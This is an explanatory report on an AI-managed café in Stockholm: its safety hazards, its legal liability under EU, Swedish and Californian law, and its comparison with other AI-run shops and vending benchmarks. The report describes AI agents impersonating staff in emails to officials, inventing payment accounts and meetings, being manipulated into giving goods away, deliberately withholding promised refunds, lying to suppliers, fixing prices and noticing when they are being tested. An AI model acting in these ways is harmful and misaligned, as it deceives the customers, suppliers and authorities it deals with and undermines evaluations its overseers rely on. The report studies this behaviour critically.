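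Researchers sometimes experiment on people without asking them. To measure discrimination, some send employers invented job applications, because employers who knew about the study would behave differently. Ethics committees may allow this if the burden is small and the study could not work otherwise. Andon Labs could make a similar argument about the first email to a new supplier. The argument is much weaker for the next fifty emails, because a wholesaler could agree to take part and still show how it deals with a muddled order. No press account mentions an ethics review of the café.

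Willison's objection is strongest for the police and the licensing department, which have to deal with every applicant and cannot charge Andon Labs for the extra work. It is weaker for suppliers, who can charge more or refuse the business, and who could make an informed choice if Andon Labs told them about the experiment when Mona opened an account. It hardly applies to customers who have read the screen and chosen to buy a coffee.

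But requiring approval for every message would prevent Andon Labs from observing much of what it opened the café to study. The company could instead meet most of the objection by letting Mona write freely to suppliers that had agreed to take part, and having a person read anything addressed to a public authority. A person who read the licensing emails would very likely have noticed the false signature.

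### Hazards that Mona cannot see

No report describes an injury or illness among the café's customers or staff. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary from April in the organisation's incident monitor, states that no direct harm had occurred. This is only mildly reassuring, because customers rarely trace an upset stomach to a particular sandwich, and a café with fewer than ten purchases on most days could go years without a serious accident under any manager.

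A customer and an academic raised the risk of harm to people early on. In remarks to AFP, Urja Risal, a customer who works in AI research, asked how Mona would react if somebody were injured. Emrah Karakaya, an associate professor of industrial economics at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, asked what would happen if a customer got food poisoning, and who would be to blame. He told the Associated Press that overlooked mistakes can harm people if a business lacks the right organisation around the AI. Blame is a legal question, but his point about organisation applies to everyday work at the counter.

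Mona's allergen information can be wrong. Mona can list the ingredients from a supplier's catalogue on the menu, but if the bakery runs out of the usual bread and sends a loaf with sesame seeds, the menu will no longer be accurate. Grzelczak can also add his own items to the menu, and Mona may not have their ingredients. Ingredient lists also don't show whether someone cut a cheese sandwich with a knife they had just used on a nut cake. A customer with an allergy should therefore ask the barista, who can check the packet, rather than rely on Mona.

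Mona cannot observe whether food stays cold enough. It bought a cold plate instead of a sandwich fridge, and how well the plate chills ham and cheese depends on the room, the sandwich and how long it sits there, so someone has to measure the temperature. If a fridge failed overnight and came back on before morning, the food might look normal to the barista too. A cheap sensor could send Mona the temperature as text, but no report mentions one.

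The same problem would arise if a delivery came while the café was locked. If the driver left a box of chilled food on the pavement at 5 a.m., the supplier's system might mark it as delivered, and Mona would count it as stock. A barista arriving three hours later would have to decide whether to throw it away.

If a customer slipped or choked, the barista would have to respond alone, because Mona could at most send text or speak. The café has four first-aid kits, one of Mona's odder purchases, but they are of little use if the barista has no first-aid training. The reports do not mention whether Mona or Andon Labs arranged any.

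As far as is known, Mona came closest to causing an injury by advising staff to cook eggs in the high-speed oven, where the eggs could have burst and scalded someone. The baristas knew better than to try it. Grzelczak had four years' experience of making coffee, and Mona had chosen him for it over applicants with doctorates. A new employee used to doing what the manager asked might have followed the advice.

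## Who is legally answerable when the agent makes a mistake?

In May, Emrah Karakaya of KTH asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer at Andon Café got food poisoning. The law on this is fairly simple, since the company that runs the café is responsible for the food it sells, even if an AI agent ordered it. The law is less settled on hiring and dismissal, where a lot depends on how much of the decision a person actually made.

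### Why Mona cannot be liable

Unlike people and limited companies, Mona has no legal personality, meaning it cannot hold rights or duties of its own. It therefore cannot owe wages, hold a permit or pay damages, so the contracts it arranges bind the company that deployed it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the Commission never proposed doing so.

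In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and it rejected that argument. The ruling does not bind Swedish courts, but they would very probably decide such a case the same way.

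Mona cannot sit on the company's board either. Under the Swedish Companies Act, only human beings can be directors, and the board is responsible for how the company organises its business. At least one person therefore has a legal duty to make sure somebody manages the café properly, even if Lukas Petersson says it has no human decision-makers.

The Northern Voices reports that the café's website names Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company, as its operator. This is second-hand evidence, and no press account cites the Swedish company register. PYMNTS names Andon Labs as the baristas' employer, but may be referring loosely to the Swedish company. A barista with a wage claim could check which company the employment contract names.

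The distinction matters because a limited company's owners do not normally have to pay its debts. If the operating company had little more than the café's dwindling balance, a seriously ill customer could win in court and still collect very little, unless the company had insurance or Andon Labs chose to pay. The press accounts do not mention insurance. Stan argues that liability becomes a harder question only when no person or company is responsible for the agent, but a customer would be in much the same position if the responsible company had no money.

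### A sandwich with undeclared sesame

Suppose the bakery substitutes a sesame loaf. A barista relies on Mona's outdated ingredient list and tells a customer the bread contains no sesame, and the customer ends up in hospital.

The EU's general food law, Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, makes the "food business operator" responsible for safe food. It defines the operator as the natural or legal person responsible for meeting food law in the business, so Mona cannot be the operator. Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011 lists 14 allergens, including sesame, that a café must declare even for unwrapped food. Swedish rules let staff give this information orally if a sign tells customers to ask, but the information must be correct. The company has therefore broken the rules, even though the barista repeated Mona's incorrect list in good faith.

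The hygiene regulation, (EC) No 852/2004, also requires the operator to identify hazards, keep procedures for controlling them and train food handlers. An inspector would ask why nobody compared the new loaf's label with the list. Saying that the AI wrote the list would not be a defence, and might suggest that the company had no adequate procedure.

Sweden's Product Liability Act makes the producer of an unsafe product pay for injuries regardless of fault, and a café that assembles a sandwich is very likely its producer. To get compensation, the customer would have to prove that the sandwich caused the illness, but not that anyone was careless. Proving the cause is much easier for an allergic reaction ten minutes after lunch than for food poisoning two days later, so Karakaya's example of food poisoning is the harder case, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

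The no-fault rule is especially useful when the manager is an AI. Under ordinary Swedish liability law, an employer pays for harm caused by its employees' carelessness, but Mona is not an employee. Without the rule, the customer would have to find a person who was careless, such as a barista who ignored the packet or someone at Andon Labs who let an agent handle allergens unchecked. The barista would rarely have to pay personally, because Swedish law makes employees liable for such harm only in exceptional circumstances.

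### Suing the maker of the software

The customer might also want to sue Andon Labs or the developer of the language model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes this easier because it counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the software's developer as a manufacturer. The directive can also cover a defective component, which in Mona's case could be the language model.

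But the directive applies only to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and Mona has been in use since the spring. It could still apply to Mona if Andon Labs substantially modified the agent after that date. Switching to another language model, as the company has done at least once, might count as such a modification.

It is also unclear whether a wrong answer makes software defective, because the directive does not treat information as a product. In the KRONE case of 2021, decided under the older directive, a newspaper had printed a health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed it was hurt, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Andon Labs could argue that Mona's statement about sesame is information too. The customer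 could reply that Andon Labs built the software to manage a café, and that it failed at this. The customer's argument seems stronger, but the courts have not settled the point.

The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and lost data. It would not compensate a wholesaler for the hours its clerk spent on Mona's emails. Even for the customer with the allergy, a claim against the café over the sandwich would be simpler than one under the directive.

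### A barista hired, messaged at night and dismissed

TVN's *Estocolmo experimenta con una cafetería completamente dirigida por IA* quotes Hanna Petersson telling AFP that Mona made the hiring decisions. This raises a problem under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

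The article makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for entering into a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if national law allows it. Mona's advertisement disclosed that an AI was hiring, but applying is not obviously explicit consent. Necessity is also a weak argument, because the company wanted two baristas and a person could have read the applications. Even where a contract or consent justifies the decision, applicants can ask for human review and contest the result. The press accounts do not mention whether Mona offered them this.

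The more independently Mona worked, the stronger a rejected applicant's case against Andon Labs becomes. Having a person who only approved Mona's choice might not protect the company, because in the 2023 SCHUFA case the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Swedish law doesn't clearly prohibit Mona's night messages. Grzelczak complained about his right to disconnect, but no Swedish statute gives workers a right by that name. The Working Hours Act does require at least 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, with some exceptions. A message that waits on a silenced phone until morning probably doesn't interrupt that rest, but a stock count that a barista has to do at 3 a.m. would. Employers must also prevent working hours from harming their employees' health, so the company would have to act if constant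 messages stopped the baristas from sleeping, even though nobody there had decided to send them.

If Mona recommended dismissing a barista, the company would need objective grounds under the Employment Protection Act to do so, unless the barista was still on probation, which can last up to six months. Courts normally expect the employer to have made clear that the job was at risk. A worker who was late as often as the one at Andon Market might well give a Swedish employer grounds for dismissal, but the case would be weaker if the manager had answered reports of lateness with "no worries".

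The agent's poor memory would also hurt the employer. A Swedish employer generally cannot base a dismissal only on events it has known about for more than two months. If a barista reported a late arrival on Slack and Mona forgot it, the company probably could not claim that it learned of the lateness when Mona found the message again months later. Similarly, if Mona approved a barista's holiday and then recorded it as absence, the company would have great difficulty treating it as misconduct, because its own manager had approved the holiday on its own system.

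### Napkins that nobody meant to order

A wholesaler that receives an order for 6,000 napkins from the café's usual address can generally expect payment. The Swedish Contracts Act of 1915 does not mention software, but a supplier can reasonably treat Mona's orders as the company's own because the company gave the agent the means to place orders and let it open accounts.

Section 32 of the act makes an exception for slips and similar mistakes, which do not bind the sender if the recipient noticed them or should have. If the café normally buys three packs of napkins and Mona types three cases, the wholesaler ought to suspect an error and ask. If the café had never ordered napkins from that wholesaler before, the wholesaler would have much less reason to be suspicious, and the company would probably have to pay.

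The canned tomato order was a different kind of mistake. Mona ordered the product it meant to order, but for a bad reason, and a buyer normally can't get out of a contract because its reason for buying was bad. Andon Labs could object that no person there wanted 22.5 kilograms of tomatoes. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades between computer programs, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody who set up Mona could have known that it would choose these tomatoes. A Swedish court would more likely ask what the supplier could reasonably understand from the order.

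Telling suppliers about Mona could help Andon Labs, because a wholesaler that knows an AI places the orders, and has already seen some strange ones, has more reason to question the next strange one. However, a careful wholesaler might add a contract term making every order from the account binding.

Under the Contracts Act, one of Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails withdraws an order only if it arrives before the supplier reads the order, or at the same time. After that, the café depends on the supplier's goodwill or its terms for late changes, because the cooling-off period for online shopping protects consumers, not companies.

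### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The food, employment and contract rules above apply to any café. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for companies that build or use AI. It classes systems as high-risk if they recruit staff, evaluate candidates, allocate certain tasks, assess workers or help decide on promotion or dismissal. Mona does at least some of this work.

Andon Labs is probably the "provider" of Mona, because it built the agent around another company's language model. A provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, make it keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The Swedish company is probably the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. A deployer has to assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months and tell workers about the system before using it on them.

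These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. In the preamble, the European Union attributes the heavy burden on companies partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that would help them comply.

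Mona hired the café's baristas in the spring, before the duties would have applied under either timetable. The duties may not apply to Mona even after December 2027, because the act largely exempts high-risk systems already in service by the start date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Switching to a new language model could count as such a change. Calling the café an experiment would probably not exempt Andon Labs, because the act's exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

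The transparency duties in Article 50 started on time, on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has published guidelines on them, according to the law firm Cobalt. Providers must design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A customer who picks up the telephone beside a screen about the AI manager probably knows, but a clerk who gets an email signed "Mona" does not, because Mona is an ordinary Swedish name. Mona sent its emails in employees' names before August, but similar emails now would very likely break the rule. Interviews like Luna's would also very likely break it if the agent disclosed that it was an AI only when applicants asked.

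The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to the café. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. A short briefing on how Mona tends to behave might be enough.

### California's law on dismissal by AI

California has chosen a narrower rule, SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives January instead, but the bill digest published by CalMatters also gives July.

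The act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying information or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The employer cannot use a result that the evidence does not support. The worker must also receive written notice of the system's role and can ask for a description of the data it used. The state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the act, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

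Andon Labs dismissed the worker at Andon Market in August 2026, so the act does not apply. It probably would not have prevented the dismissal if it had. People at the company prompted and reviewed Luna's recommendation, so they did not rely on Luna alone, and they may not have relied on it primarily. If they did rely on it primarily, the act would have required independent evidence of the lateness. They seem to have had some, because they counted more late arrivals than Luna had recorded. The clearest change under the act would have been the written notice.

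The act would do more for a worker whose AI manager got the facts wrong. *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports chronic absenteeism when the worker's file shows protected leave. The employer cannot dismiss the worker on the basis of that report. Mona could make the same error if it forgot that it had approved a worker's holiday and counted the days as absence.

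The act does not cover Luna's choice of whom to hire. A 2025 bill would have regulated hiring and most other employment decisions, but Newsom vetoed it. The GDPR is broader in that it can protect rejected applicants as well as dismissed workers, but it has no general rule that a person must corroborate a dismissal. The EU has a stricter rule for platform workers, such as many food couriers. Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states must apply from December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to end their contract, but it does not cover the café's baristas because they are not platform workers.

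### The labour inspection and the OECD entries

Lukas Petersson is the only known source for the claim that the café passed a labour inspection. Lichtenberg reports the claim from a conference on 1 June, without naming the authority or saying when the inspection took place. The Swedish Work Environment Authority probably did the inspection, within about six weeks of the opening. No press account quotes the authority or any of its documents. Its files are generally open to the public on request, so a reporter could check the claim.

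The authority lists any faults the employer has to correct, and closes the case if it finds none or once the employer corrects them. It does not award a pass mark, so "passed" could mean that inspectors found no problems, or that they found some and Andon Labs fixed them. The authority supervises health, safety and working hours, but not pay, hiring or dismissal. An inspection could have dealt with Mona's night messages, but a good result would not show whether Mona had treated job applicants lawfully.

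The other official-looking record is the café's entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the entry's summary, no direct harm has occurred, but this contradicts its explanation, according to which the AI "directly led to violations of labor rights" and harmed an employee's well-being. The OECD classes the café as an incident on the basis of that explanation. The page labels both passages as AI-generated and warns readers not to report them as the official views of the OECD or its members. It describes no inspection by the OECD, so it adds no independent evidence of a breach.

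The monitor's entry on the San Francisco dismissal, OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), is even less reliable. It is also machine-generated, and it attributes the dismissal to the AI without mentioning the people who made the final decision. It counts the case as an incident because of the shop's financial losses rather than the dismissal.

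## Do other AI-run businesses show the same faults, and do better models cure them?

Most of Mona's faults also appear in other trials of AI-run businesses. Anthropic and Andon Labs have put agents in charge of office vending machines and a shop, and researchers have tested newer models in simulations, where every model can start with the same business. Newer models break down less often over long runs and make more money, but most still manage stock worse than a simple formula, and some lie to suppliers when lying is profitable.

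### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It researched products on the web, set prices and dealt with customers, all Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler, so no outside supplier had to deal with its mistakes.

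Claudius lost money, mainly because it was bad at charging for things. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up.

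Customers soon talked Claudius into discounts. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Mona's second email in a colleague's name also followed a correction that did not last.

The oddest episode began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. It claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never took place, in which security explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic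 does not know what triggered the episode. Vendo also wrote false information into its own memory, though in a milder form, when it recorded purchases it had not made.

A second report from December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the working procedures at about the same time, and employees were growing tired of asking for discounts, so the result does not show how much the better models contributed.

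Claudius was still easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Its chief executive was a second AI agent, but Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim about a vote to name that agent and announced that a man called Mihir now held the post.

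Andon Labs was running similar machines elsewhere. According to its safety report, it had seven by August 2025, which had used six language models and served more than 500 people. Total sales were just over $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine, and the company notes that this is not profit.

### The newsroom machine

Anthropic wanted tougher customers, so it offered the vending machine to journalists. The trial began in mid-November 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine*. Claudius ordered the stock, set the prices and answered the newsroom's messages, while a second agent acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that they started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.

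Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, then told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius obeyed, and every price on the machine dropped to zero, according to FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025). Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, writes that the team ended the trial after three weeks and that the machine went bankrupt, while Stern, in *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.

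The newsroom used both the old and newer versions of Claudius, and ran its machine in the same months that Anthropic had mostly profitable weeks. The customers probably explain the different results. An agent that makes money from polite colleagues can still lose it to people who try to outwit it with every purchase, so profit in a friendly office is weak evidence that an agent can resist persuasion. Andon Café has had an easier time with customers than the newsroom did, because most of them pay a barista.

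### Andon Market

At Andon Market, an agent had far more money to lose. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a shop and make a profit, according to Stan. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model about a year newer than the one in Anthropic's first trial. Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, and stocked the shop with books, candles, prints, games and its own merchandise.

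Luna's purchases resemble Mona's. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and put the remaining 999 on the shop floor. It also bought too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it chose one in Afghanistan, apparently because it got stuck near the top of an alphabetical list of locations. Its logo, a moon with a face, came out slightly differently each time.

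Other problems came from poor organisation. Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division at the Beth Israel Deaconess medical centre, tried to buy two mugs. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the employee in the shop to take payment, whereas Mona's baristas could sell coffee to customers. Torous and Noorily exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving contradictory instructions and payment links that failed, and the mugs arrived broken.

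Reports of the shop's finances seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Thirteen days after opening, Luna wrote in Andon Market's post that revenue was growing. Revenue growth is easy for a new shop to achieve and leaves out costs. In August, Stan reported that the shop had made sales but no profit, and it was still losing money in September.

Accounts conflict on how much profit matters. Stan says that making a profit was the only instruction Luna received, but also reports that Andon Labs never expected the shop to make one. The store lead, Felix Johnson, told Axios, "We're not pushing sales." The shop's costs are covered for three years, so it can stay open however badly Luna trades, and its survival isn't evidence of good management.

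### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a paper by the founders of Andon Labs, describes a simulated vending machine that, unlike a real shop, can be restarted from its opening day with a different model. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders by email, and another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A sub-agent stands in for the person who fills the machine and collects the cash.

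Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. Once a day, the software calculates sales from the prices, the product range, the weather, the day of the week and the month. The agent can read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can store unlimited notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of unsold goods.

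Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of $2,218 over five runs. One person, who had no prior knowledge of the task and spent five hours on it, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they repeated the task. One human result cannot confirm this, though it seems plausible for such a simple business.

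Most breakdowns began with a small mistake about a delivery. A supplier's email gave the arrival date, and the agent assumed the goods would be there that morning. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine and got an error because the goods had not arrived yet. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but in one run Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent increasingly extreme legal threats, until one gave the supplier one second to pay. Mona's repeated "EMERGENCY" emails look like a mild version of this.

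Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents failed because their context windows filled up. They found almost no correlation between the day the window filled and the day an agent stopped selling. Sonnet stopped 51 days after its window filled, on average, which does not rule out forgetting, since text starts to drop out only when the window is full. But Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled, so lost text can't generally explain its failures. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger window did worse than those with a smaller one.

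These results weaken Hanna Petersson's explanation that a limited context window likely causes the café's ordering mistakes. Her company had found a year earlier that agents can lose track of a business even when all the relevant text is still in their context window.

### Where the scores stand now

A harder successor to the original test runs for a full simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late or fail, and customers ask for refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechFeed reports that an agent again starts with $500, but one run now takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens.

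Scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Claude Opus 5 led at the end of July with $11,182, though Opus 4.8, released between these two Claude models, did worse than its predecessors.

Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the same year, more than five times the July record. Nobody has shown that a person would find that strategy without knowing how the simulation works, so the figure is a better measure of the room for improvement than of ordinary human skill. It seems to conflict with what Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg in June about Anthropic's office machine: "I don't actually think humans can do much better." The two claims could both be true,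 since an office fridge has few customers and may offer little extra profit to earn. But the article gives no figures for the machine, and Petersson's claim comes from the company that runs it.

Andon Labs also has a version called Arena, in which several agents compete and can email, trade with and pay one another. In the round of 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that figure seems to be the model's average when it played alone.

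### AutoVend and the formula that beat four models

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests stock control on a larger scale than a single vending machine allows. Researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun and several universities published it in October 2026. In the simulation, one agent manages 20 vending machines across factories, campuses, housing, commercial sites and offices for 180 days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products, which expire after 30 or 90 days. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and each visit to fill a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers based customer demand on six months of sales from real machines, but had to assume how customers respond to prices.

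They compared five language models with a fixed inventory rule. The rule uses the newsvendor calculation from the example of the cinnamon buns, and adds a stock target for each product. Take an invented drink that sells 5 bottles a day on average. Delivery takes 3 days and the next order is a week away, so the stock has to last 10 days, or about 50 bottles. If daily sales typically vary by 3 bottles, independently from day to day, sales over 10 days vary by about

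3 × √10 = 9.5.

Suppose the profit on a bottle makes it worth meeting demand 80% of the time. If sales follow a bell curve, this requires a reserve of 0.84 × 9.5, or 8 bottles, and the target is 58. With 20 bottles in stock and 15 on the way, the rule orders

58 − 20 − 15 = 23.

The rule updates its estimates from the last 30 days of sales, drops products that sell badly, and tries small price changes. It always subtracts goods that are on the way, so it cannot reorder napkins just because the first delivery has not arrived.

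| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted (%) | Shelf space filled (%) | Growth per dollar of model cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60 | 89 | 1,117 |
| Fixed rule | 211 | 0.17 | 65 | Not applicable |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27 | 61 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85 | 82 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16 | 32 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60 | 42 | 1,920 |

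All five models made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rule, and it did so in all three of its runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same problem that Mona had in the summer. It wasted the least stock, but a machine it controlled had nothing to sell a quarter of the time. The rule wasted almost as little and finished with twice as much money, so avoiding waste did not require empty shelves.

The last column ranks the models differently, although GLM-5.3-Flash is the second-placed model on both measures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash comes first because a run cost only about $3 in tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol comes last at about $240. But an owner with these 20 machines would still do better with GPT-6.1 Sol. At seven yuan to the dollar, it cost less than 1,700 yuan more in tokens than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and produced about 175,000 yuan more growth. The ranking matters more for a business with very low sales,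 such as Andon Café in November, where even a modest token bill can exceed the day's revenue.

The models made some basic mistakes in managing stock. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, when the warehouse already held 2,158. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the day before, and added four items. GLM-5.3-Flash tried four deliveries that the warehouse could not supply, corrected itself, and tried the same four again five days later. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning, so there is little sign that the agents learned from experience. Changes in the weather and holidays could explain part of the slowdown, and the sample is small, at three runs per model in one simulated world.

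### Refunds that never arrived

In a simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine business. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, the model agreed but later decided not to pay because "every dollar matters", TechRadar reports. The same model got a 40% price cut from a supplier by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer, and invented competitors' prices to bargain with other suppliers, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

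*Claude Opus 4.6* (Manthorpe, 2026) quotes the agent's instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance", which sets one goal and no limits. A $3 refund lowers the final balance by $3, but a real shop pays it because an angry customer may stay away, complain publicly or go to court. In the original Vending-Bench, sales depended on things such as price and weather, and customers did not remember how the agent had treated them. If the newer version works the same way, an agent that promises a refund and never sends it keeps the $3 and loses no sales. Lying to a supplier about a rival's price also has no penalty if the supplier can't check. An agent that takes the instruction literally will therefore find dishonesty useful without being told to be dishonest.

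Lying is a different fault from forgetting. Mona's lost holiday approvals and an unpaid refund can look the same to the person affected, but Opus 4.6 had not forgotten the refund when it decided not to pay. Forgetful agents also make mistakes that hurt themselves, such as paying for the same delivery twice, while the lies nearly always favour the agent. More memory would help an agent keep promises it would otherwise forget, but it would not stop the agent from deliberately breaking them, and it might help it keep its lies consistent.

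The profit instruction is only part of the explanation. Hanna Petersson's summary of Mona's instructions doesn't include the phrase "whatever it takes" and asks the agent to be friendly, yet Mona still wrote to officials in employees' names to get a faster reply. Other models have behaved better in the same kind of simulation. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Andon Labs ran the contest, but this account comes from Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes GPT-5.5. If it is accurate, an agent can win without cheating.

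Honesty has not improved steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by that model and fewer agreements to fix prices with competitors, along with lower scores. But a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, falsely told a supplier that a rival was quoting less, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock to control his prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, it fixed prices with competitors in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 also colluded with its rivals in the Arena round of 24 July, the day before Anthropic described it as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed. In that round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

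Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. It may have treated the lies as moves in a game, and it might be more honest with a real bakery. But a model that can recognise a simulation may also behave well in a test and worse outside it. Mona's emails to the licensing department are better evidence of how an AI manager behaves outside a simulation, because the officials were real.

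### Which faults newer models have reduced

Agents have improved most clearly at keeping a business going for a long time. In early 2025, agents running a single vending machine often stopped selling within weeks or months. By October 2026, all 15 runs in AutoVend lasted 180 days and made money with 20 machines. Agents still make smaller mistakes. Luna lost its own attendance policy, and Vendo lost track of orders when about 25 people wrote to it at once. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is really good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by "a hundred things in parallel". A café manager has many small tasks at once, so it benefits less from the improvement than an agent running vending machines does.

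Stock control has improved too, though more slowly than the simulated profits suggest. Sonnet 3.7 sold goods at a loss, which none of the newer models seems to do regularly. But four of the five models in AutoVend still did worse than a formula that costs almost nothing to run on an ordinary computer.

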